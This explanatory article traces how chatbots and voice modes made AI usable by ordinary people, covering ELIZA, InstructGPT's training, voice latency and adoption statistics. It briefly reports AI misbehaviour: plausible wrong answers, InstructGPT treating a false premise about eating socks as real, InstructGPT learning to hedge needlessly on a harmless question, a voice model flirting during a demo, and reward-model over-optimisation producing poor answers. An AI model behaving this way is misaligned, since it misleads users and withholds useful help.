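# Talking to AI: how chatbots and voice changed who uses AI, and the effects on trust and dependence

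## From programming languages to ordinary speech

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation with a person in ordinary language, in writing or aloud. The best-known chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue or answer a piece of text. For several years, most people couldn't use these models because doing so took some programming. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT on a web page where anyone could type a request. In 2023, it let paying users speak their requests instead.

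Ordinary speech made computers easier to use. It also put people in conversation with a machine, and people have habits in conversation that they don't have when using a spreadsheet, such as confiding in the other party or giving them the benefit of the doubt.

### Learning the machine's language

For most of the history of computing, users had to translate what they wanted into instructions a computer could follow. Suppose someone has a list of monthly expenses and wants to see the largest first and know what the list shows. Sorting the list takes three lines of Python, a common programming language.

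```
expenses = {"bus": 60, "rent": 900, "food": 310}
for item in sorted(expenses, key=expenses.get, reverse=True):
    print(item, expenses[item])
```

To write this, the user must know that names go in quotation marks, that `sorted` puts the smallest first unless they add `reverse=True`, and how to run a program. A single missing bracket stops the program from running. The program prints only the sorted list. To learn that rent takes 71 per cent of the total, the user has to think of that calculation and write it too.

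Typed commands shortened the work. On a Unix computer, `sort -k2 -rn expenses.txt` sorts a list of expenses, but the user has to remember that `k2` means the second column and `rn` means numbers in descending order. Menus, which Apple's Macintosh brought to a wide market in 1984, left less to remember because the choices were on the screen. The user could select a column and click "Sort". Touchscreen phones later removed the need for a mouse. But a menu offers only the actions its designer included, and none let the user ask what the data showed.

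Voice assistants came next, with Apple's Siri in 2011 and Amazon's Alexa in 2014. They originally matched speech to a fixed set of commands. Software turned the sound into words, picked the command that the words most resembled, and filled in the details, so "set a timer for ten minutes" became the timer command with "ten minutes" as the duration. Alexa could add bus fare to a list because Amazon had built a list command, but it could sort expenses only if a developer had built an add-on for that and the user remembered its name. It could not have answered a question about why rent came first. In one respect this was a step back from menus, because users again had to remember what they could ask.

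### ELIZA

Attempts to let people type whatever they liked are much older than Siri. In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built what most histories count as the first chatbot. Weizenbaum (1966) explained how it worked in *ELIZA*, hoping the explanation would dispel its magic. Users wrote normal sentences on a typewriter connected to a shared computer, but left out question marks because the computer took them as a command to delete the line.

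ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords and applied a template for the highest-ranked one. For "It seems that you hate me", the template looked for "you" followed at some point by "me". It split the sentence into four parts ("It seems that", "you", "hate", "me"), discarded the first, and put the third into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". Any other words between "you" and "me" would have gone in the same place, whatever they meant. When ELIZA found no keyword, it printed an empty remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

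The rules came from a separate script. The famous one, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who lets the patient lead. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can seem to know nothing without arousing suspicion. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has some purpose in asking. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the patient.

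An often-repeated story comes from a second paper, Weizenbaum's *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967). His secretary, who had watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine, asked to try it. After a few sentences she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He offered this as a sign of how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding, and his complaint was technical, that it did so by hiding its misunderstandings. By 1976 he was alarmed. Berry and Ciston (2024), who set the two accounts side by side, quote his book of that year, in which he recalled being startled at how deeply people became involved with DOCTOR. He now thought that even a very short exposure "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

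The anecdote is thin support for that. It concerns one person and one short session, and she may have wanted privacy from her employer without having any delusion about the program. Weizenbaum gave better evidence in the 1966 paper, where he wrote that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he did not say how many. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum built the program to study such reactions. The 1966 paper proposed experiments, such as telling people that they were talking to a machine and finding out what the conversation then led them to believe about it, but Weizenbaum never ran them. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* instead describes ELIZA as a technical demonstration and the reactions as a surprise. Shrager's account is better documented, and his evidence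 includes an outline, signed by Weizenbaum, of further experiments.

Weizenbaum came to oppose computer therapy. According to Smithsonian magazine, he called it "an obscene idea" when the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby promoted it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, answered that using programs as therapists would be moral if it cured people.

### From completing text to answering requests

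DOCTOR accepted any sentence but could do almost nothing with it. In 1967 Weizenbaum described a newer ELIZA that did useful work: given the radius of a ball in plain English, it could calculate the area. But the script for this recognised only about a dozen keywords, and answered most other sentences with "I didn't understand you". For the next half-century designers faced much the same choice between a program that took in anything but did little and one that was useful to people who kept to its commands, as Siri and Alexa were. Large language models were the first programs that could accept ordinary speech on any subject and do useful work with it.

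When OpenAI (2020) offered its GPT-3 models in June 2020, users had to give them text to continue rather than simply talk to them. Selected developers got access through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. The developer sent some text and the model continued it, trying to match the pattern. OpenAI called this interface "text in, text out". To sort a list of expenses, a user might write two or three jumbled lists, each followed by its sorted version, then add their own list for the model to continue from. Sorting took no special syntax, but the user needed access, some code to send the text, and a sense of how the model tended to continue it. OpenAI was also wary of letting the public type freely. It reviewed each application before launch, and it regarded those that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt as especially open to misuse.

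ChatGPT, a free application of that kind, opened on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) had trained it on conversations, so it acted on requests and could handle follow-up questions. The person with the expenses could now type, "I spent 60 on the bus, 900 on rent and 310 on food. Put the biggest first and tell me what stands out." ChatGPT would return the sorted list with a sentence about the rent.

Users no longer need to know syntax or the names of commands, but they do need to know what they want and have some way to judge the answer. Python reports an error when a bracket is missing, whereas a sentence that wrongly puts rent at 61 per cent of the total reads as smoothly as one with the right figure. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that ChatGPT sometimes gave wrong answers that sounded plausible. A slight change of wording could also turn a refusal into a correct answer, and the model usually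 guessed what an ambiguous request meant when it should have asked. Today's models would rarely make a mistake with three numbers, but on harder questions, users who could not have worked out the answer themselves still have difficulty checking it.

Speech followed within a year. OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) announced a voice mode for paying users on 25 September 2023, with a choice of five voices. One model turned speech into text, a language model wrote the reply, and a third model read it aloud (Willison, *Hello GPT-4o*, 2024). GPT-4o, which OpenAI presented on 13 May 2024, did all of this in a single model. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives an average response time to speech of 320 milliseconds, about as quick as a person in conversation. The public got the text and image features first and the new voice mode later. Fortune (2024) reported that the audio kept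 cutting out at the launch demonstration, and that the voice commented on a researcher's outfit in a flirtatious-sounding tone after coaching him through an algebra problem.

The latest step came in July 2026, when OpenAI introduced its GPT-Live models. According to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026), they can listen and speak at the same time, and users can pause to think without being interrupted. Voice costs more to run than text, but costs had fallen enough for OpenAI to include free users. Atty Eleti, OpenAI's product lead for voice, told reporters that speech could in time become "the primary interface to computing".

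### General-purpose chatbots and companion apps

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are general-purpose chatbots. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, are mainly for friendship, romance or role-play. Their users typically talk day after day to the same character, which has a name and a personality.

Companion apps and general-purpose chatbots use much the same technology. VentureBeat listed Replika among the companies that tried OpenAI's GPT-3 interface before its launch in 2020. But the products have different aims. A companion app has failed if its users feel nothing for the character, while a general-purpose chatbot can be useful to someone who has no feelings about it. Their uses overlap, since people tell ChatGPT about their divorces and someone on Character.AI may want help with homework. Still, people who seek out a companion app usually want company, so a finding about them may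 not apply to people who opened ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet.

### Trust, reliance and dependence

Five terms describe how people respond to chatbots, and everyday speech runs them together.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The belief that a chatbot is competent and well-meaning | A man thinks ChatGPT would give sound tax advice, though he has never asked it for any |
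| Reliance | Acting on what a chatbot says | A cook asks how long to roast a chicken and sets the timer to match |
| Overreliance | Accepting a chatbot's output when it is wrong, or when the person would have done better without it | A student crosses out her own correct answer and copies the chatbot's wrong one |
| Emotional dependence | Feeling that one needs the chatbot, and distress when it is unavailable | A widower who talks over each day with a chatbot lies awake upset when the service is down |
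| Problematic use | Excessive or compulsive use that harms other parts of life | A teenager chats until three most nights, keeps meaning to stop, and misses morning classes |

Trust is an attitude, so researchers measure it by asking people about it. Reliance is behaviour, which they measure by watching what people do or asking them later what they did. People can trust without relying, like the man in the table, or rely on an answer they only half believe because they are in a hurry.

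Relying on AI isn't bad in itself. A cook who asks a chatbot for help is probably better off for asking. To call this overreliance, we have to know that the answer was wrong or that the person would have done better alone. That is easy to establish for a quiz question but very hard for advice about a marriage.

Emotional dependence and problematic use overlap more, and researchers usually measure both with questionnaires. But the widower may manage the rest of his life well, and the teenager may feel little for the chatbot yet be unable to stop using it. Weizenbaum's secretary fits none of the last three rows. She wanted to type something in private, and nobody recorded what happened afterward.

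### What a randomised trial can show

Suppose a survey finds that people who talk to a companion app every day are lonelier than people who never do. The app may have made them lonely, or they may have started using it because they were lonely. A recent divorce could also have caused both. The survey cannot show which explanation is right, however many people answer it, and statistical adjustment can account only for causes the researchers measured.

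A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance. Researchers might take 1,000 volunteers and toss a coin for each one. Those who get heads use a chatbot daily for a month, and those who get tails go without. Recently divorced people then end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, as do people with any other trait, including traits nobody recorded. If the groups differ at the end by more than luck would explain, the assignment caused the difference.

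We can calculate how large a gap between the groups chance alone is likely to produce. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the loneliness scores, a measure of how widely they spread around the average. With 500 people in each group, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of *s* × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.06*s*. If the chatbot had no effect, a gap of more than twice the standard error would occur only about one time in twenty. The same design can compare voice with text by giving half the volunteers one and half the other.

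Random assignment protects only comparisons between the groups it created. If some people in the chatbot group choose to talk for an hour a day and others for five minutes, and the long talkers finish the month lonelier, that result has the same weakness as the survey, because nobody assigned the minutes. Trials also tend to last weeks, which may be too short for an attachment to form, and a volunteer whom researchers send to a chatbot may react differently from someone who went looking for one. Trials are also a poor way to measure how common something is. To learn what share of users feel distress when their chatbot is unavailable, researchers have to survey a representative sample of them.

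## How a chatbot handles typed and spoken requests

### Training a model to follow requests

A large language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A program runs the model on a huge amount of writing, much of it from web pages, and adjusts it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. To write at length, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

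This procedure rewards guessing what usually follows a request, which on a web page may be an answer or another request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples from GPT-3. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. This was a fair guess, since a page with one writing exercise often has several. Asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 might go into gravity, relativity and the Big Bang when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old.

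GPT-3 often had the ability to do what people asked. It answered the question about the code roughly half the time, and developers could improve the odds by putting worked examples before the request. InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built from GPT-3, made such examples much less necessary. They trained it in three steps.

1. **Demonstrations.** About 40 contractors wrote good answers to requests. They made up most of the requests themselves, and the rest came from OpenAI's customers. The team trained GPT-3 on some 13,000 prompts of this kind. The model was still learning to continue text, but in this text a request was always followed by an attempt to fulfil it.
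2. **Comparisons.** For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The team used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score.
3. **Practice.** InstructGPT wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training program made high-scoring answers more likely.

In the second step, if answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, the reward model estimates the chance that a contractor prefers A as 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent and a lead of three gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. Because the scores only approximate what people like, a model trained too hard to maximise them can produce high-scoring answers that read badly.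 The third step therefore includes a penalty for drifting far from the model produced by the first.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 was first given worked examples. They preferred InstructGPT's answers even when they came from a version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. The extra training took less than 2 per cent of the computing power and data used in the original training, so OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the method as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had.

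Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. They ran this check because the original judges had also supplied training data and might have been favouring answers that matched their own taste. But the requests in these tests came from customers, so the contractors had to guess what the customers wanted, and they agreed with each other only about three-quarters of the time. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. The team suspected that the model had learned to hedge because their own instructions told contractors to reward humility.

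### What plain language gives up

Unlike a line of code, a request in plain language usually leaves much unstated. Someone who asks for a week's itinerary in China in July may want to hear about visas and summer storms but not think to say so. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models fill such gaps. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products), wrote prompts that stated only some of them, and checked the answers against all of them. In 41 per cent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. The figure was 71 per cent for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 23 per cent for those that apply only in some circumstances, such as a weather warning.

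Spelling out every requirement did not solve the problem, because accuracy on each one fell by up to 19 per cent as the list grew. The models in this study, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, are now old. The stronger ones were better at guessing unstated requirements, so current models probably do better still, but no model can guess a requirement that only the user knows. Yang and colleagues point out that the problem is worse for developers, whose prompts have to work for many people, than for someone in a chat who can ask again.

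Code is also repeatable. The command that sorted the expenses gives the same list every time, whereas a chatbot usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Answers may still vary when developers turn the randomness off. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that, with the randomness off, an open model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

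The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of its additions. The wording of an answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is. The researchers rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test, their best version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

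Updates cause larger changes. Yang and colleagues found that when a company replaced a model with a newer version, performance was almost twice as likely to drop sharply on unstated requirements as on stated ones. A 2024 update made GPT-4o 48 per cent less likely to produce answers that were easy to skim.

The loss of error messages may matter most to ordinary users, because a chatbot can answer a question without pointing out that it rests on a false assumption. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The answer gave several theories, one credited to "some experts", and only then included a caveat that there was no hard scientific evidence. Current models are much better at catching such questions, but when they miss one, nothing on the screen marks the answer as faulty.

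### Two ways to build a voice mode

ChatGPT's first voice mode chained three models: a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser. A smaller program in front of them, called a turn detector, used silence to determine when the user had finished speaking.

Only words pass between the three models (the speech recogniser, the language model and the synthesiser). If a user pauses for a long time and then says "I'm fine, I suppose" in a shaky voice, the language model receives the same four words as it would from someone cheerful. The user's accent is lost too, which does no harm if the recogniser got the words right. If it misheard them, which happens more with some accents and languages than others, the language model has no recording to check. The synthesiser then has to guess from the words alone how the reply should sound. The advantage of this design is that a developer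 can use any text model in the middle, so people who speak can have the same model as people who type.

A speech-to-speech model does the work of all three. It takes in and produces sound, so hesitation, sarcasm and accent can reach the part of the system that generates the reply, and it can whisper if asked. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain how OpenAI's models came to preserve details that transcription had removed. They are engineers describing their own product, though, and do not report how accurately the models interpret a shaky voice.

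OpenAI's speech-to-speech model also fell behind its text models. According to the programmer Willison (2026), ChatGPT's voice mode ran until July 2026 on a model from the era of GPT-4o, which dated from 2024. For much of that time, someone who asked a hard question aloud got an older model than someone who typed it.

### Response time

Latency is the delay between the end of a question and the start of the reply. The table works through an example for a sequential system, in milliseconds. The language model figures are median measurements for GPT-4o under favourable conditions, from Call Centre Helper's *The Sub-Second Shortlist*. The rest are round numbers chosen for illustration.

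| Stage | Each stage waits for the one before | Stages overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for silence | 500 | 500 |
| Speech recognition | 300 | 100 |
| Language model | 528 | 351 |
| Speech synthesis | 300 | 150 |
| Network | 100 | 100 |
| **Total** | **1,728** | **1,201** |

In the right-hand column, the recogniser works while the user is still talking, and the synthesiser starts as soon as it has the first words of the reply. This saves about half a second.

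People respond much faster than these systems. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, a review by Levinson and Torreira (2015), puts the usual gap between speakers at about 200 milliseconds. In a study of ten languages summarised in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, the gap before the answer to a yes-or-no question averaged 208 milliseconds, ranging from 7 in Japanese to 469 in Danish. A later estimate from 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, is 59 milliseconds. Compared with a 200-millisecond gap, the slower system in the table takes almost nine times as long to respond and the faster one six times as long.

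Faster programs cannot close this gap while the system waits for silence. Even if every other stage in the table took no time, the user would still wait 500 milliseconds. To reply after 200 milliseconds, people must predict how the other person's sentence will end and start preparing their answer before it does. Waiting for silence would take too long, since Levinson and Torreira estimate that a listener needs about 200 milliseconds to recognise a silence and at least another 200 to react, and preparing even a single word takes over 600.

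Designers also can't just shorten the wait, because the pauses people make before they carry on speaking are on average about 140 milliseconds longer than the gaps between two speakers. A detector that goes by the length of the silence will therefore interrupt people who are thinking, keep people waiting after they have finished, or do some of both.

In 2024, OpenAI reported that the old design had average delays of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, which are 14 and 27 times the gap between turns in human conversation. GPT-4o came much closer to the human gap, with an average of 320 milliseconds and a minimum of 232. Agora, a company that sells technology for live audio, still measured a similar delay for the old design in 2026, at about five seconds per turn. The 320 milliseconds probably leaves out part of users' wait, because the new voice mode still used a turn detector,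 and waiting for half a second of silence would alone take longer.

A long delay can also suggest something nobody intended. Levinson and Torreira report that in human conversation, gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before unwelcome answers, and listeners know this. They describe a caller who asked whether someone would be in the office on Monday, heard two seconds of silence, and answered his own question with "Probably not."

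### Listening while speaking

With a turn detector, the model has to wait for the user to finish before it can reply, much like someone using a walkie-talkie. To let users interrupt, the system listens for sound during the reply and stops talking when it detects some, so a cough or a murmured "mm-hm" can also stop it.

Systems like GPT-Live are called full-duplex because they can listen and speak at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the model decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use another program. It needs no turn detector, and it can say "mhmm" while the user is still talking. Because it processes words and intonation as they arrive, it can in principle judge whether a sentence sounds finished, much as people do.

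Agora compared GPT-Live with its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode. It tried 60 times to make each system stop talking without a real interruption. Advanced Voice Mode stopped 22 times and GPT-Live once. GPT-Live's typical reply came only 205 milliseconds sooner, but its delays varied only a fifth as much. It was also slower to stop when someone did interrupt, and it sometimes joined in conversations between other people in the room. These are one company's tests, but the trade-off between false stops and slower reactions makes sense, because a system that ignores more coughs will probably need longer to detect a real interruption.

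Quick replies leave little time for reasoning. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* (2026) reports on GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model OpenAI released to developers in spring 2026. Raising its reasoning setting from minimal to high increased its score on a test of spoken questions from 71.8 to 96.6 per cent, but the time it needed to produce audio rose from 1.12 to 2.33 seconds. GPT-Live handles this by dividing the work between a voice model and a slower, stronger model. If someone asks whether Friday's rail strike affects their train, the voice model can keep chatting while the stronger model works on the question, then give the answer when it is ready.

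Continuous speech makes other parts of the product harder to build. ChatGPT shows a conversation as separate written messages, but overlapping speech doesn't divide easily into messages. Uberti and Malkani explain that the server makes a provisional transcript and may change the wording, or who said what, as more sound arrives. Safety checks also have to run during the conversation. The system described in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) can interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call, but it cannot take back words the user has already heard.

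### Voice products in late 2026

ChatGPT Voice runs on GPT-Live-1 for paying users and on a smaller version for free users. At its launch in July 2026, OpenAI reported that more than 150 million people a week talked to ChatGPT, including those who only dictated their messages. Users can choose among nine voices, ask for more or less reasoning, and have the chatbot search the web or translate as they speak. It can also show on-screen cards for subjects such as weather, stocks and sport. At launch it could not take in live video or a shared screen, so users had to switch to an older voice mode for those. By August it could operate the user's computer through the ChatGPT desktop app.

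Businesses can build the same technology into their own websites, apps and customer-service systems, so people may talk to a ChatGPT-style voice without opening ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) announced the developer version on 10 September. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times reported in *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026) that an update, GPT-Live-1.1, followed on 19 November.

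OpenAI has close competitors. On the test of spoken questions mentioned above, four models scored within one percentage point of each other in spring 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview tied with OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, while Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 and Step-Audio R1.1 Realtime scored slightly higher. OpenAI also offered developers a separate translation model, which takes in speech in more than 70 languages and produces it in 13, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI has 3 new AI voice models*.

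### Memory of past conversations

A language model does not change when someone talks to it. It can handle a follow-up question because the chatbot's software sends it the earlier conversation again with each new message. A model can take in only so much text or sound at once, and a long call can reach that limit. According to Uberti and Malkani, one copy of the model in GPT-Live keeps talking while the system condenses the conversation so far and loads the condensed version into a second copy. The system then switches to the second copy without a pause.

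Memory across conversations works in a similar way. The software saves notes about the user or searches old chats, then adds whatever seems relevant to the text the model receives. Suppose a user mentions a peanut allergy in March and asks for a noodle recipe in June. If the software saved a note about the allergy, the model can leave out peanuts even though the request didn't mention them. Memory can supply some of the unstated requirements that Yang and colleagues found models missing, specifically those that depend on the user's circumstances. ChatGPT's voice mode also has memory, so users don't need to repeat themselves aloud.

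Memory also makes answers harder to predict. Two people can type the same question and get different answers because of what each said months ago. An old note can keep affecting answers after the facts have changed, for instance when someone has given up a diet or left a partner. The user may not notice, since the system adds the note to what they typed.

### Hearing an answer instead of reading it

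Someone comparing three phone contracts on a screen can skip the introduction, find the prices and look back and forth between them. A listener hears the words in order, at the speaker's pace. At about 150 words a minute, a 450-word answer takes three minutes to hear, even if the listener wanted only one number near the end. To compare the first contract with the third, the listener has to remember the first or ask to hear it again. A person in a spoken conversation also usually hears a single answer one time, while the contractors who trained InstructGPT had at least four written answers to rank.

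Spoken answers are also harder to check. A written answer can include a link next to a claim, which the reader can click to see whether the source supports it. A voice can name the source, but the listener then has to find it. ChatGPT's on-screen cards and transcript help people who are looking at the screen, but many people use voice because they aren't. OpenAI's examples of voice use include hands-free help around the house and chatting on the way to work.

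A full-duplex voice system listens while it speaks, so a user who hears a surprising figure can interrupt to ask where it came from. But the answer will also be spoken, and the same model may have produced both the figure and the explanation.

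## Who uses chatbots and who still does not

### Use in the United States

For *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 49 per cent use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, up from 33 per cent in August 2024. Nearly a quarter use one every day.

The survey's margin of error is 1.6 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the rise. But Pew changed its question. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard of chatbots, "Have you ever used" one, and counted everyone else as non-users. In 2026 it asked everyone, "Do you ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could answer yes to the old question and no to the new one, so the new wording probably makes the rise look smaller. Asking everyone may have made the rise look larger, but only slightly, since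 few people can have used a chatbot without having heard of any.

Age makes the largest difference. Two-thirds of adults under 30 use chatbots, as do 61 per cent of those aged 30 to 49, 42 per cent of those aged 50 to 64, and 23 per cent of those 65 and over. Use also rises with income, from 41 per cent of lower-income adults to 66 per cent of upper-income adults. Men and women now use chatbots at nearly the same rate (50 and 47 per cent), but in 2024 men were 11 points ahead. Men are still more likely to use a chatbot every day (27 per cent against 20). The survey leaves out teenagers, but by autumn 2025 nearly two-thirds of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot, according to eWeek's *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows*.

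The appendix to the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* has a longer series for ChatGPT alone. The table shows the percentage of each age group that uses it.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18 | 33 | 21 | 13 | 4 |
| 2024 | 23 | 43 | 27 | 17 | 6 |
| 2025 | 34 | 58 | 41 | 25 | 10 |
| 2026 | 44 | 61 | 55 | 37 | 19 |

In 2023, adults under 30 were about eight times as likely to use ChatGPT as those 65 and over, but by 2026 they were about three times as likely. Most of the recent growth came from people over 30, and use among the oldest group nearly doubled in a year. Use among the youngest rose three points, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance, though Pew also changed the wording of this question in 2026, which may hide some growth. The gap between the youngest and oldest still grew in percentage points,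 from 29 in 2023 to 42 in 2026.

Pew's tables divide users by income, not education, but Eurostat has good figures on education in Europe. According to its *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), a third of people aged 16 to 74 in the European Union had used generative AI (chatbots and other tools that produce text or images) in the three months before a 2025 survey. The share was 49 per cent among people with a high level of education, 26 per cent among those with a medium level, and 22 per cent among those with little or none.

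Some of that difference could come from age or income, since Euronews (2026) reported that people in the richest households were the main users in 22 EU countries. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, adjusted for both in a survey of 1,906 Italian speakers. Graduates' odds of using a chatbot (the number of users divided by the number of non-users) were still about 1.7 times those of non-graduates. In the same survey, women under 35 were 5 percentage points less likely than men of that age to use chatbots, and the gap was 17 points among people 65 and over.

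Respondents to the Italian survey had volunteered, mostly after seeing it online or in the news. Eighty per cent of them had used a chatbot in the past year, whereas Eurostat found that 20 per cent of people in Italy had used generative AI in the past three months. The longer period cannot explain most of that gap. The survey is therefore useful for comparing groups, but not for estimating how many Italians use chatbots.

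### What people send to ChatGPT

Surveys depend on what people remember and choose to report, but *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is based on the messages themselves. The team of OpenAI researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming sampled 1.5 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. To protect users' privacy, no researcher read the messages. GPT-5 sorted them by topic, by whether they concerned work, and by what the user wanted, using up to ten earlier messages for context.

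The researchers checked the model's sorting against human judgments of a separate set of conversations. Some messages are still hard to classify. For example, "make this email more polite" may or may not be for work, and the model had no information about the user's job.

The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent in mid-2024 to more than 70 per cent a year later. Work messages more than tripled over that year, but non-work messages grew eightfold. More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work messages came from people sending more of them the longer they had been using ChatGPT, so new users with different interests were not the main cause.

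Three topics made up nearly 80 per cent of messages. Practical guidance, such as tutoring or a workout plan, accounted for 28 per cent, writing for another 28 per cent, and seeking information for 21 per cent. Much of the writing was editing or translating text the user had supplied. Programming made up only 4.2 per cent of messages, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9 per cent.

The programming figure is a poor measure of how much code AI writes, because the study did not cover the dedicated coding tools that professional programmers often use, or companies' own accounts. OpenAI's current statistics, which run to September 2026, have the same limitation. *Signals individual data* (2026) includes only accounts that individuals generally manage, and warns that it probably understates technical and business use. The 4.2 per cent does show that people without programming skills, or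 with no wish to use them, took up ChatGPT for ordinary tasks.

The researchers estimated the gender balance from users' first names. Among users with typically masculine or feminine names, the share with feminine names rose from 37 per cent in January 2024 to 52 per cent in July 2025. Names are a rough guide, and the method leaves out users whose names fit neither group. But Pew asked people directly and found that identical shares of American men and women use ChatGPT, and two such different methods are unlikely to share the same error.

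The gender balance among ChatGPT users varies between countries. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users with feminine names sent clearly more messages than those with masculine names in Brazil and Poland, but far fewer in Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people were using ChatGPT by August 2026, and that users over 35 sent a larger share of messages than a year earlier in nearly every country.

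### Richer and poorer countries

By May 2025, ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones, and in August 2026 OpenAI reported that the gap between countries was closing. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) instead found a widening gap between the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and the Global South. It estimates that 27.5 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 in the North used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4 per cent in the South and 17.8 per cent worldwide. The gap was 12.1 percentage points, up from 9.8 in the first half of 2025.

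Both can be right, because fast growth from a low starting point may add few users. If use rises from 1 to 4 per cent in one country and from 20 to 30 per cent in another, the first has grown much faster but the gap has widened by seven points. That cannot be the whole explanation, though, because in Microsoft's figures the South grew more slowly even in relative terms. The share of people using AI rose by about 18 per cent in the South over this period and by 20 per cent in the North.

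The companies also measure different things. OpenAI counts only ChatGPT use and leaves out countries where it does not operate, such as China. Its recent comparisons rank countries by messages per person, and a country can rise in that ranking while falling further behind the leaders. Microsoft estimates the share of people who use any of several AI products. It starts with data its own software collects, then adjusts for other devices and internet access. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that Microsoft's estimates rest on limited data for Russia, Iran and parts of China, and omit AI features inside other software. Microsoft puts American use at 31 per cent, well below Pew's figure. Comparisons between countries are probably more reliable than the figures for each country, and they leave little doubt that richer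 countries are still far ahead.

Microsoft attributes the gap to differences in access to electricity and the internet, and in digital skills. About a third of people in the Global South are not online, and making chatbots easier to talk to will not help them until they can get online.

### How much of the spread the interface explains

Chatbots may have spread because anyone could use them without learning commands, and OpenAI's history lends this some support. Jan Leike and John Schulman, who worked on ChatGPT, said in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than its predecessors. Developers had been able to use the same basic models through the API for almost a year. When OpenAI put one behind a chat window, it had a million users within five days. According to an account quoted by Willison, the highest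 guess in an OpenAI betting pool on the number of users in the first week was 100,000.

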